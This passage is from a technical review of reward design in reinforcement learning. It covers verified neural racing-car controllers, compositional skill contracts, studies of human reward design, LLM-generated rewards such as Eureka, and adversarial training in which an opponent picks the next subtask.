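Checking the first condition takes far more computing. Ivanov and colleagues used Verisig, a tool that combines the neural network with the equations for the car's motion and calculates a set containing every state the car could reach. The set is always somewhat too large, and the excess grows as the calculation continues. Over a whole lap, the set would soon touch a wall, even if the real car never did. Dividing the track solves this because the calculation restarts from a known box at each hand-off.

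Straights need an extra step because they can be any length above a minimum. A car near the right edge of the allowed region may drift slightly out of it before the controller steers it back, so it is hard to prove that the car never leaves. Ivanov and colleagues instead proved that the car reaches a smaller set of states and keeps returning to it, and that between returns the car stays within the limits of the post-region and moves forward.

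### A window eight centimetres wide

An algorithm finds the final regions automatically. It starts with small boxes and simulates the car from random states inside them. If the car ends up outside the box where it should have finished, the algorithm enlarges that box to include the car's end state. The algorithm fails if a box would have to include a state from which the car crashes, or would exceed its preset limits.

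For the LiDAR car, all five segment types ended up with the same pre-region. The car has to enter between the middle of the 1.5-metre lane and 8 centimetres to the right of it. Its heading may be off by at most about a quarter of a degree to one side and a ninth of a degree to the other. It has to be moving at its top speed of 2.4 metres per second, so the proof doesn't cover a standing start. The region extends 24 centimetres along the track, the distance the car travels between steering decisions.

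The narrow window made the proof feasible. When the car can be anywhere in a large region, a given laser beam might hit either of two walls, and the verifier has to follow each possibility as a separate branch, so the number of branches can grow exponentially. In a small region, most beams can hit only one wall, and the calculated set of reachable states also starts out small. The reward that steered the car towards the middle was therefore designed partly to make verification easier. The car may well succeed from many states outside the window, but the proof doesn't cover them.

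Much of the difficulty comes from the sensor. In the version with exact positions, each type of turn took less than two hours of computing, even though the window was 30 centimetres wide.

### What the proof cost

For each turn with LiDAR, Ivanov and colleagues enlarged the window slightly, divided it into 1,000 pieces and verified each piece separately on an 80-core machine. The totals below are their average time per piece multiplied by the number of pieces. The last column shows how long the proof would have taken if the controllers could switch exactly when the car crosses into a new segment. The window's 24-centimetre extent along the track would then disappear, and 20 pieces would be enough.

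| Turn | Average hours per piece | Total hours | Total hours with instant switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 degrees right | 5.80 | 5,800 | 44 |
| 90 degrees left | 7.08 | 7,080 | 48 |
| 120 degrees right | 12.22 | 12,220 | 59 |
| 120 degrees left | 11.41 | 11,410 | 57 |

The four turns took about 36,500 hours of computing in total, or 19 days if all 80 cores were busy throughout. Allowing for a delay of up to a tenth of a second multiplied the total by about 175. A real controller has such a delay, so the lower figures apply only to an idealised car.

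The 120-degree turns took roughly twice as long to verify as the 90-degree ones. They have more open space, so the beams can reach more walls, and the car has to steer harder, which magnifies small errors in the calculation. Some pieces split into more than 70 branches and took over 60 hours. In some places the corner is also out of the sensor's range, so the car may misidentify the turn as a straight and use the wrong controller. The proof has to cover these cases too. The neural networks accounted for only about 5% of the computing time, and the rest went to calculating the car's motion and the geometry of the beams.

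More recently, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, studied a different problem, highway driving, without following the car through time. They start from an abstract driving model that is guaranteed never to lead to a collision, however long the car drives. They then check that a neural network's outputs stay within what the model allows whenever a chosen safety condition holds. However, they have to assume that each of up to three further cars is faster than the car behind it.

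Any such proof is about a model of the car, but in the 2019 study Ivanov and colleagues also ran verified controllers on a physical car. It drove safely about 90% of the time when every reflective surface was covered, but crashed more often when the surfaces were uncovered because reflected beams gave false distances. They reproduced these sensor faults in simulation but could not train a controller that coped with them. The 2019 controllers were trained with the simpler reward, but the 2021 proof also assumes that every beam returns the correct distance.

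### Contracts between subtasks

The racing car's proof requires that every exit suit every possible next segment and that no skill ever fail. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) relaxes both requirements. It assigns each skill a set of entry states, a set of exit states, a time limit and a minimum success probability. From any of its entry states, the skill must reach one of its exit states within the time limit with at least that probability.

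The contracts also have to fit together. For any two skills, the exit states of the first must lie either entirely inside the entry states of the second or entirely outside them. A planner can then tell which skills may come next without knowing exactly where the last one stopped. If skills $1$ to $n$ run in a fixed order and meet their minimum probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, then

$$\Pr(\text{task completed}) \geq p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_n$$

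Neary and colleagues also run the calculation backwards, using an algorithm that takes a required probability for the whole task and calculates how reliable each skill has to be. They tested it in a labyrinth where each skill crosses one room, some rooms contain lava, and the agent has to reach the goal with a probability of at least 0.95. The algorithm first chose the shortest route, which used four skills. Two needed a success rate of about 0.97 and two needed nearly 1. But the agent's actions went wrong 10% of the time, and the success rate of the skill for one lava room never exceeded 0.88. The algorithm then switched to a detour and trained its five skills instead. Each needed a success rate of 0.99, which gives $0.99^5 \approx 0.951$ for the whole route, just above the target.

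This approach puts the knowledge about good exit states into the condition for completing a subtask, so the reward needs no extra term for it. In one version of the labyrinth, the agent rolls a ball and completes a subtask only when the ball is within half a metre of a chosen point and moving at no more than half a metre per second. The engineer still has to know that a slow ball is a good starting point for the next room.

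In a simpler grid version, a reward of 1 point for reaching an exit was enough. The rolling ball needed more guidance, so it received a penalty at every step in proportion to its distance from the exit. This gave the agent a reason to roll into the lava, since that ended the episode and stopped the penalties. Neary, Samyal and colleagues added a penalty for touching lava to prevent this (*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, 2023).

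The guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory. It requires each skill to reach its minimum success rate from every entry state, but Neary and colleagues estimated that rate from 300 runs that started in random entry states. The average can be high even if the skill does badly from a few of those states. They mention Hoeffding's inequality as a way to account for sampling error. With 300 runs, it turns an observed success rate of 99% into a guaranteed average of about 92%, at 95% confidence. With five such skills, the guaranteed success rate for the whole task would be about 66%. This bound is pessimistic, and in the grid labyrinth the measured success rate closely matched the prediction. The method also needs far less computation than the racing car's proof. Training for the grid labyrinth took about 25 minutes on a laptop.

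Neary and colleagues also tested whether skills could be reused in new layouts. They built four labyrinths from the same six rooms and gave each skill the agent's position relative to that skill's entry point, rather than to the start of the labyrinth. The agent trained three skills for the first labyrinth. In the second, it reused two of them and trained one more. By the fourth, it needed no further training, and before the agent entered that labyrinth, the algorithm predicted that it would meet the 95% requirement. As with the racing car, this is mainly evidence that skills work in new orders. The second labyrinth also shows that a new skill can be added without retraining the old ones, provided that its entry and exit states fit theirs.

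### What people supplied and what a new segment would need

Neary and colleagues supplied the entry and exit states, the time limits, the required success rate for the whole task, and a reward. The skills they trained worked in new arrangements of known rooms, all of which were simulated.

For the racing car, people chose the five segment types, wrote the reward and revised it several times. They also set limits for the regions, modelled the car's motion and worked out which wall each laser beam would hit. They supplied no demonstrations and no values for individual exit states. The resulting car could provably handle any number of segments of these five types, in any order. Ivanov and colleagues did not test it on a new type of segment, and the 2019 trials give reason to doubt that it would cope with faulty sensor readings.

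To add a 60-degree bend, someone would have to describe its geometry to the simulator and the verifier. Unless an existing controller could drive it, they would also have to train a new one, probably with new reward weights. The new controller would have to bring the car back into the same narrow window. If it couldn't, the window would have to grow, and the proofs for the other segments would no longer cover every way of entering them.

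For the car that knows its exact position and segment, the old proofs would otherwise still hold. For the LiDAR car, however, the networks that identify segments would need retraining to recognise a sixth type. Each segment's proof covers those networks as well as the controllers, so changing them would invalidate the proofs for all the old segments, including those for the four turns, which took 36,500 hours of computing.

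## What reward design costs in human work, and how far language models replace it

Ivanov and colleagues revised their racing-car reward three or four times before they could verify the result, but one project is weak evidence of how hard such work usually is. Studies of how researchers write rewards give broader support to Jothimurugan and colleagues' complaint about the expertise required, though they contain less evidence about the time.

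### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts. Of these, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error, which means writing a reward, training an agent with it and adjusting the reward until the agent does well enough.

They then gave 30 people an hour each to design a reward for a toy problem. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to keep the agent free of hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward of only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

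The simplest reward gives 1 for every step on which the agent is fed and 0 otherwise. It matches the aim exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it, yet 97% of participants added shaping. Sixteen of the 30 (53%) submitted a reward that did not match the task, because in at least one of the 12 possible layouts the policy that maximised it was worse at keeping the agent fed than the best policy. Such errors were easy to miss, since 11 of these 16 rewards worked when food and water were close together.

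Many rewards also worked better with some learning algorithms than with others. Booth and colleagues studied the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layouts. Fifteen of them (68%) had discarded a reward that, with at least one of three standard algorithms, kept the agent fed for at least four more steps per 200-step episode than their final choice did. That threshold is low, but some differences were much larger. One participant discarded a reward that kept a standard agent fed for an average of 28 steps per episode during training, and submitted one that kept it fed for 0.2.

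In a separate test, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents learned from them at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.07, where 1 means the same order). An engineer who changes the learning settings may therefore have to redesign the reward.

Some of the participants were experts only in a loose sense, since anyone who had passed an in-depth course qualified and seven were undergraduates. An hour is also a short time for the task. However, most real rewards have more than four numbers to set.

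### A reward that kept the agent drinking

Most participants (83%) chose rewards by ranking the four states by how good each seemed. Only 30% mentioned how the rewards would add up over time. This matters here because drinking is a subtask that makes eating possible, and a bonus for not being thirsty is a shaping term. One participant gave the agent a reward of 0.3 for every step on which it was hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy under that reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

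Another participant's reward worked in some layouts and failed in others. It was 1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 when it was only one of the two, and −0.05 when it was both. By a rough calculation, waiting at the water earns just under 0.5 per step. If the food is three steps from the water, going back and forth earns about 0.6 per step, so the agent goes to eat. If the food is nine steps away, the agent often becomes thirsty before it arrives, and going back and forth earns only about 0.4, so it does better to stay at the water. The participant remarked during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could keep the agent there.

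The same 0.5 is therefore harmless when the next subtask is easy to reach but does serious harm when it is hard to reach. The bonus in the two-exit example had a similar weakness, since it helped before right turns but reduced the agent's reward before left turns. Potential-based shaping avoids the problem because the agent would earn nothing by waiting at the water.

### Rewards for driving

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found comparable faults in published work. Of 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, at least 13 used shaping, such as a penalty for changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. For nine papers, they could compare the scores for a trip that ends in a crash halfway and for a car that stays parked. One of the nine concerned a racing video game, where real-world standards don't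 apply. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash the higher score. Even under the stricter of the other two, driving would score higher than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk teenager. All eight teams that described their design process had used trial and error.

With a heavier crash penalty, an agent that still drives badly may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a light penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. The designer then has to choose a schedule as well as a weight.

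Agents trained with different sensible rewards can drive very differently. In *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing*, Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2021) trained a simulated F1/10 car with each of six rewards. All six gave 1 for a completed lap and −1 for a crash, and five added a term at every step. A conventional controller followed a planned racing line, and a neural network adjusted the controller's steering to avoid randomly placed obstacles. Evans and colleagues tuned the reward weights by hand, then tested each trained agent over 1,000 laps with obstacles.

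| Term added at each step | Lap time, empty track (s) | Lap time, obstacles (s) | Laps completed, obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 11.1 | 99.8% |
| Progress along the centre line | 8.5 | 10.0 | 95.8% |
| Progress along the racing line | 9.6 | 9.9 | 98.3% |
| Speed along the centre line, minus distance from it | 9.5 | 9.4 | 99.9% |
| Speed along the racing line, minus distance from it | 8.5 | 8.8 | 94.3% |
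| Penalty for steering | 9.8 | 10.2 | 97.0% |

In the two rewards based on speed, replacing the centre line with the racing line cut 0.6 seconds from the lap time with obstacles but raised the number of failed laps from about 1 to 57 in every 1,000. Progress along the centre line tied for the fastest time on the empty track, so someone choosing a reward there might well have picked it, but it was mediocre once obstacles appeared. The steering penalty was meant to produce smooth, fast lines through the bends, but the car kept to the middle of the track and took the corners badly.

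These studies make a good case that reward design takes expertise and that experts often get it wrong. None of them measures how many hours it takes to produce a finished reward.

### Letting a language model do the trial and error

*Eureka* showed in 2023 that a language model could take over much of this loop. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used GPT-4 as follows:

1. A script extracts the parts of the simulator's code that define the agent's state and actions. GPT-4 receives these with a short description of the task.
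2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions as Python code.
3. The system trains an agent with each one that runs, and scores the agents with a fitness function, a measure of success that people supply.
4. The system summarises in text how each component of the best reward changed during training, along with the fitness score.
5. GPT-4 reads that reward and the summary, then writes 16 new versions. It may change a weight, replace a formula or add a term.

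For each task, Ma and colleagues ran the five-round loop five times, which makes up to 400 training runs. Across 29 simulated robot tasks, the resulting rewards improved on those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks by 52% on average, and matched or beat them on 24 tasks (83%). Without the summaries of individual components, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

The comparison put *Eureka* at a disadvantage because Ma and colleagues kept learning settings that other researchers had tuned for the human-written rewards. Booth and colleagues' results suggest that such tuning matters a great deal. But *Eureka* also had an advantage, since it could try hundreds of rewards and keep whichever scored best on the measure used in the final comparison.

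When Ma and colleagues started *Eureka*'s search from a human-written reward, the result outperformed both that reward and the one *Eureka* found without it. They suggest that people are good at knowing which variables matter but worse at turning them into a reward. This is consistent with the difficulty Booth and colleagues' participants had setting the four numbers in a reward.

*Eureka* takes exit states into account only if the fitness function does. If someone used it for the racing car and scored each turn separately, the search could keep a reward that lets the car finish a turn facing a wall. Scoring whole laps would count against such exits, but a person would have to realise that this was necessary. In one of Ma and colleagues' demonstrations, a simulated hand spins a pen by moving it through a series of orientations. A policy trained to reach random orientations could not complete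 a single spin. Further training on the actual sequence, with the same reward, enabled it to spin the pen many times in a row.

Later systems mostly refine the search. *Eureka* builds each round on the best reward from the round before. *R^2E* (2026) notes that after a bad round, *Eureka* therefore no longer builds on better rewards found earlier. *EvoNav* (2026), which writes rewards for robot navigation, gives its language model several performance measures after each training round so that the model can correct particular weaknesses. The search still takes a lot of computing. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) avoids this by having the model rewrite the robot's controller after a single trial, but notes that training gives better final performance on some tasks.

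### Rewards for whole sequences

Some newer systems also use the language model to divide the task. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o write a list of subtasks, a function that identifies the current one, and a score for progress through the whole task. They used the score as a potential and added a bonus for success. Their method succeeded close to 100% of the time on some robot-arm tasks where rival methods succeeded less than 15% of the time.

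They also tried using the progress score directly as the reward. The agent's reward kept rising during training, but its success rate rose and then fell, probably because a robot holding an object near its goal, with a progress score of 0.9, can collect 0.9 at every step without finishing. With the potential-based version and a discount factor of 0.99, it loses 0.009 for each step it waits there. Using GPT-4o's score directly thus had the same flaw as the bonus for drinking, and the potential-based version, which is based on a 1999 theorem, fixed it.

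In *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2026) build rewards from a behaviour tree, a structure that robot programmers use to decide which behaviour should run at each moment. For each subtask, GPT-5 writes one condition for being near the relevant object and another for having completed the subtask. The agent is rewarded when a condition becomes true and penalised when it becomes false again. GPT-5 also lists the actions the agent may use at each stage.

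A solver, a program for checking logical statements, then searches for cases where the conditions are wrong. In one grid world, GPT-5 had defined "open the door" as complete when the door's state was "open". But the simulator listed the door as missing when the agent stood in the doorway, so walking through it would have counted as undoing the subtask. The solver found the error, and GPT-5 corrected it.

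The penalties for undoing a subtask can be essential. When a gripper had to move a block to one of two targets, agents that received a one-time reward for each subtask almost never succeeded, perhaps because they lost nothing by dropping the block after being rewarded for grasping it. With the penalties, agents succeeded more than 60% of the time. In the hardest grid world, with four subtasks, also restricting the agents' actions raised the success rate from at most 70% to at least 80%.

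However, this reward treats every completed grasp alike, even an awkward one. The solver checks that all the subtasks can stay complete until the end, but not whether each exit state is a good place to start the next subtask. The method compensates for this by having a single policy learn the whole sequence, so rewards from later subtasks still influence how it finishes earlier ones. Zhang, Gao and colleagues' method also relies on this.

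*SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps skills separate but lets success at later skills influence the training of earlier ones. The paper tests this on Craftax, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials and makes tools. A language model reads the game's manual and proposes skills, each with preconditions, effects, a completion test and a reward, and a planner puts them in order. To train a new skill, the agent first runs the skills that lead up to it, and training continues to update all of them.

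The learning algorithm adjusts each action according to its advantage, which estimates how much better things went after the action than the agent expected:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight on later surprises shrinks. If a skill trains alone, the sum stops when the skill ends. Zabounidis and colleagues let the sum continue into the next skill, so an exit state that causes trouble later lowers the advantage of the actions that led there. For example, the skill for collecting iron learns not to rush for the ore if that would leave the agent weak and next to an enemy. The completion test checks only whether the agent has iron, and nobody had to write a rule about health or enemies.

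The agent collected a diamond in 88.2% of games, compared with 46.9% for the best rival. It reached a deep level called the Gnomish Mines in 9.1% of games, and no rival reached it at all. Much of the gain came from correcting the language model's estimates. The model first estimated that a diamond required 19 wood, 11 stone and 3 iron, then reduced these to 9, 5 and 1 after comparing them with successful games. Without such corrections, the agent collected a diamond in 67.3% of games. The main ablations don't remove the link between skills, so they don't show how much the better exit states contributed.

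Training for one goal also left Zabounidis and colleagues' agent worse at an easier one. It entered the dungeon in only 58.4% of games, compared with 96.5% for the best rival. The rivals earned reward for every achievement in the game and had learned fighting skills that the single-goal reward did not encourage.

### Rewards computed from a plan

Shaping can also come from a formal description of the task. A reward machine is a small diagram of stages, with rules for moving between them and a reward for each move. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, use one to estimate the value of being in state $s$ at stage $u$:

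$$V(s, u) \approx \max_{u'} \left[ V_{\varphi}(s)\,\bigl(r + \gamma\, v(u')\bigr) \right]$$

$V_{\varphi}(s)$ estimates how close the agent is to meeting the condition $\varphi$ for moving to stage $u'$, $r$ is the reward for that move, and $v(u')$ is the value of the new stage. Because $v(u')$ ignores the state of the environment, the estimate treats all ways of completing the current subtask as equally good. It reflects how well placed the agent is for the next subtask only after the agent moves to the new stage. Li and colleagues use the estimate as a potential and train one policy on the whole task, so this limitation can slow learning but shouldn't change which policy is best.

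In their robot simulation, the agent learned to pick up three boxes in a given order every time, although no recorded run in its earlier training data involved more than one box. Shaping by stage alone, without $V_{\varphi}(s)$, never succeeded.

Jewett and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control*, ask an expert for a simplified map of the environment, such as a grid of cells, and a rule for placing each real state on it. A planner finds the shortest route to the goal from every cell, and the potential of a state is minus the length of that route. In Dietterich's maze, such a map would supply the door values that the programmer had to guess. The potential scores exit states by the work that remains, but it can't distinguish between states in the same cell. If the map ignores speed, an agent that enters a cell slowly gets the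 same potential as one that enters too fast and is about to hit the wall.

### What is left for people to do

| System | What decides the value of an exit state | What people supply | Generalisation tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | The fitness function, usually for one task | Simulator, task description, fitness function | None without a new search for each task |
| Zhang, Gao and colleagues | Later reward, through a single policy | Description of the state variables, success test | Other robot-arm tasks, with lower success |
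| Potteiger and colleagues | Later reward, through a single policy | Tree template, basic conditions, model of the environment for the solver | Same sequence with different objects; navigation in a drone simulator |
| Zabounidis and colleagues | Later reward, passed back between skills | Manual, symbolic description of the state | Changed crafting recipes, after the model revised its skills |
| Li and colleagues | Later reward, through a single policy | Reward machine, 350 runs driven by hand, code to label them | New combinations of known conditions, with new training for each |
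| Jewett and Saisubramanian | Length of the remaining route on the map, plus later reward | Map, rule for placing states on it | New layouts without further training |

Language models can now choose reward terms and weights, which half of Booth and colleagues' participants failed at. They can also divide a task into parts and write its completion tests if they have access to variables such as "door open" or "iron: 2". These variables are easy to get from a simulator. For a robot that sees only camera images, someone has to build or train detectors first, and for a single task that may take longer than writing a reward by hand.

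Knowledge of which exit states are good still comes from other sources. Jewett and Saisubramanian get it from an expert's map, while the other methods for sequences let the agent continue into the later subtasks and learn from the results. Those agents learn only about the sequences they practise, so a skill that has always been followed by the same subtask may still end in a bad state for a different one.

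## Training against an opponent that picks the next subtask

Jothimurugan and colleagues prepare skills for any subtask that might follow by training them against an opponent. Each time the agent completes a subtask, the opponent picks the next subtask that will go worst from the state the agent ended in. If the car leaves a bend too close to the left-hand wall, it soon has to take whichever turn is hardest from there, so it learns to leave bends in positions that suit every turn.

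### The rules of the game

People supply a fixed set of subtasks, each with a reward and a region of states in which it counts as complete. The car has five subtasks, one for each type of track segment. Its reward for a step in subtask $\sigma$ is

$$R_\sigma(s, a, s') = -\lVert s' - c_\sigma \rVert^2 + B \cdot \mathbb{1}(s' \in F_\sigma)$$

where $s'$ is the state after the step and $c_\sigma$ is the centre of the exit region $F_\sigma$. The last term adds a bonus $B$ when the car enters that region. If $B$ is large enough, runs that complete more subtasks earn a higher discounted reward.

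The agent learns one skill per subtask. A task is an endless sequence of subtasks, since a finite one can continue with dummy subtasks that bring no reward. Jothimurugan and colleagues score a set of skills $\Pi$ by its expected reward on the worst sequence $\tau$:

$$J(\Pi) = \inf_{\tau} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_{\sigma_t}(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the subtask under way at step $t$, and $\inf$ denotes the lowest value over all sequences. A skill has no information about which subtask comes next, so it can't use one exit before left turns and another before right turns, as the better-informed agent does in the two-exit example. It needs a single way of finishing that suits every possible next subtask.

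The next step is to treat the problem as a zero-sum game, in which the opponent gains whatever the agent loses. The agent acts during each subtask, and the opponent acts only between subtasks, when it picks the next one. This choice takes no time, so the discount factor doesn't apply to it.

This opponent is somewhat stronger than the objective $J$ requires, because it can react to each exit state, whereas the sequence in $J$ is fixed before the run starts. Suppose a robot drifts by chance, leaving through the left half of an exit in half of its runs and through the right half in the others. From the left half, the next left exit is worth 8 and the next right exit is worth 2. From the right half, these values are swapped. The robot can expect 5 on any sequence fixed in advance, but an opponent that sees which half the robot used can hold it to 2 every time.

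Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that a set of skills scores at least as high on $J$ as in the game, so a good score in the game guarantees a good score on every fixed sequence. The guarantee can be loose. If the robot could also approach slowly and pass through the exact middle, where either next exit is worth 4, the slow approach would score higher in the game (4 against 2), even though the fast one is better on every fixed sequence (5 against 4). The two scores are equal if the starting state, the environment and the skills are all deterministic, because the opponent can then work out the whole run beforehand.

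### The value of an exit in the worst case

Let $V(s, \sigma)$ be the value of state $s$ while subtask $\sigma$ is under way. At an exit, the software re-expresses the state relative to the new segment, which turns $s$ into $\hat{s}$. The extended value covers both cases:

$$\bar{V}(s, \sigma) = \begin{cases} \min_{\sigma'} V(\hat{s}, \sigma') & \text{if } s \text{ is an exit state of } \sigma \\ V(s, \sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

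The minimum runs over all possible next subtasks, and it serves as the continuation value of the exit state. The Bellman operator, a rule for improving a table of value estimates, then looks one step ahead:

$$(\mathcal{F}V)(s, \sigma) = \max_{a} \left\{ R_\sigma(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, \bar{V}(s', \sigma) \right\}$$

where $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The formula is the usual one for a single agent, except that it contains a minimum at each exit.

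Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that this operator is a contraction. If two tables of estimates differ by at most $d$, then after one application they differ by at most $\gamma d$. Taking the minimum preserves this bound because changing every entry by at most $d$ changes the lowest entry by at most $d$. Repeated application therefore converges to the game's optimal value $V^{\star}$ from any starting table. At $\gamma = 0.99$, 459 applications reduce the error to below 1% of its original size. An agent that always picks the best action according to $V^{\star}$ plays the game optimally.

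Which side commits to its policy first also makes no difference. The players take turns, so an algorithm only needs to take a maximum and a minimum. If they moved simultaneously, as in rock-paper-scissors, the best policy might have to be random, and the algorithm would have to solve a small matrix game in every state.

A second procedure trains the subtasks separately and in parallel. It treats each subtask as a short problem that ends at the exit, with $\bar{V}$ there as the terminal reward. After solving all the subtasks, it updates $V$ and repeats. If the estimates start at zero, the first round trains each skill as if nothing followed. The second round accounts for the worst single successor, and after $n$ rounds the values reflect sequences of $n$ subtasks. This resembles Dean and Lin's 1995 method of repeatedly revising exit values, but uses the worst successor instead of a particular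 one. The procedure converges to $V^{\star}$ even if each round performs only a few updates per subtask and doesn't fully solve any of them.

The agent can also learn from experience when the probabilities $P$ are unknown. Jothimurugan and colleagues adapt Q-learning to do this. Their algorithm keeps an estimate for every combination of state, subtask and action, and after each step it moves the relevant estimate towards the reward plus $\gamma\bar{V}$. The estimates converge with probability 1 if the agent keeps trying every combination and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The proof assumes that the software can convert coordinates at a hand-off.

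These convergence results are for finite sets of states and actions. The racing car's states and actions are continuous, so neural networks have to approximate the values, and convergence is no longer guaranteed.

### ROSAC step by step

For continuous problems, Jothimurugan and colleagues built ROSAC (Robust Option Soft Actor-Critic) on an existing algorithm, soft actor-critic. Soft actor-critic trains two kinds of network, a critic that estimates the value of each action and an actor that chooses actions. It also pays a small bonus for varied behaviour, which encourages exploration. ROSAC has one actor and one critic for each subtask, along with a slowly changing copy of each critic that keeps the training targets steady. It works as follows:

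1. The agent starts a run and acts with the skill for the current subtask. Every step goes into a shared memory.
2. When the agent reaches an exit, the algorithm estimates the value of each possible next subtask from there. With probability $1 - \varepsilon$ it chooses the one with the lowest value, and otherwise it chooses at random. The run then continues.
3. The algorithm draws a batch of past steps and computes a target for each critic. The target is the reward plus $\gamma$ times the estimated value of the next state. If the next state is an exit, the algorithm uses the lowest value among the possible next subtasks.
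4. It moves each critic towards its targets, and each actor towards actions that its critic rates highly.
5. It moves each critic's copy 0.5% of the way towards the current critic.

The minimum determines which sequences the agent practises in step 2 and how much an exit is worth in step 3. If the car leaves a bend at an angle that makes right turns hard, the critic for right turns gives that exit a low value, which becomes part of the target for the bend's final steps. As training continues, this value spreads backwards through the bend, so the car learns to finish facing straight along the next segment.

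In the published pseudocode, each batch also updates every skill. A step the robot took toward the left exit therefore also helps train the skill for the right exit, scored with the right exit's reward.

ROSAC needs no separate network for the opponent because the existing critics provide enough information to choose the next subtask. With only three or five subtasks, the algorithm can compare them all at every exit. The opponent's choices always reflect the agent's current weaknesses, and there is no second learner to destabilise training.

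However, the opponent chooses well only if the critics are accurate. If a critic's estimate for its skill is too high, the opponent rarely chooses that subtask, so the agent gets little of the experience that would correct the error. The random choices in step 2 guard against this. Taking the lowest of several noisy estimates also gives a result that is too low on average. If all five next segments were equally good and each estimate had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest estimate would average about 1.2 below the true value.

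### Parallel training with dataset aggregation

AROSAC, the asynchronous version, trains the skills in parallel. In each iteration, it freezes the value estimates and runs ordinary soft actor-critic on every subtask separately for 10,000 steps. When the agent reaches a subtask's exit, it receives the worst-case value as a terminal reward.

Skills that train separately need suitable starting states, and AROSAC gets these by dataset aggregation. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced this technique in 2011 for imitation learning, in which a program copies an expert. A program that copies a driver makes small errors, which take it into positions the driver never faced. Dataset aggregation collects the positions the program itself reaches and trains it on those as well. AROSAC pools the exit states of all the skills after converting their coordinates. Every skill then starts from states drawn at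 random from the pool, so it practises after every possible predecessor, including itself.

States never leave the pool, so it keeps some awkward exit states that only early, poorly trained versions of the skills produced. Practising from them takes time but may widen the skills' initiation sets. The pool also requires a simulator that can put the agent into any stored state. ROSAC doesn't need this because its runs continue from one subtask to the next.

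Dataset aggregation trains later skills on exit states that would otherwise be unfamiliar to them. Some exit states block later subtasks, and the terminal reward trains earlier skills to avoid those.

### Tests in rooms and on racetracks

Jothimurugan and colleagues tested both algorithms in two simulated environments. The first is the series of identical rooms with three exits each. The robot is a point in the plane that chooses its speed and heading and has to get around L-shaped walls. The tests used sequences of up to 5 rooms, and the results are averages over 10 training runs.

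The second environment simulates the F1/10 car. The agent receives 1,081 laser readings and controls throttle and steering. The tests used tracks of up to 25 segments, and the results are averages over 5 training runs. The learning curves extend to about 300,000 steps in the rooms and 500,000 on the tracks.

Two opponents chose the test sequences, one by picking each subtask at random and the other by using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences and concentrates on the promising ones. The tree-search opponent scored a point whenever it picked a subtask that the agent could not complete in time. This kind of test is useful because skills may do well only against the opponent they trained with. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) uses a similar check on simulated robots, freezing the trained policy, then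 training a new adversary against it. But tree search can miss the worst of 300 quadrillion tracks, whereas the 2021 proof covered all of them for the car in that study.

The two new algorithms competed with four others:

| Method | How the agent starts a subtask in training | What it learns about later subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| ROSAC | Where the previous skill stopped | Worst-case value at the exit |
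| AROSAC | From the pool of exit states | Worst-case value at the exit |
| DAGGER | From the pool of exit states | Nothing |
| NAIVE | From states that people chose | Nothing |
| MADDPG | Where the previous subtask ended | Later reward, against an opponent network |
| PAIRED | Where the previous subtask ended | Later reward, against an opponent network |

ROSAC and AROSAC outperformed all four baselines in both environments and against both opponents, with ROSAC ahead of AROSAC. The paper doesn't explain why AROSAC did worse, but one possible reason is that its terminal rewards come from the previous iteration and are out of date by the time the skills use them.

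The most informative comparison is between AROSAC and DAGGER, which differ only in the terminal reward. DAGGER's failure on long sequences is therefore good evidence that the agent has to learn the value of an exit.

The results against the random opponent and the tree search were similar. Jothimurugan and colleagues explain that with so few subtasks, a random opponent often picks a difficult combination, such as a right exit after a left one. About 41% of random five-room sequences contain a left exit followed directly by a right one. A random track of 25 segments has about a 64% chance of containing one given segment type directly followed by a different given type, so a skill set with one serious weakness would also fail on most random tracks.

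### Why the other two opponents did poorly

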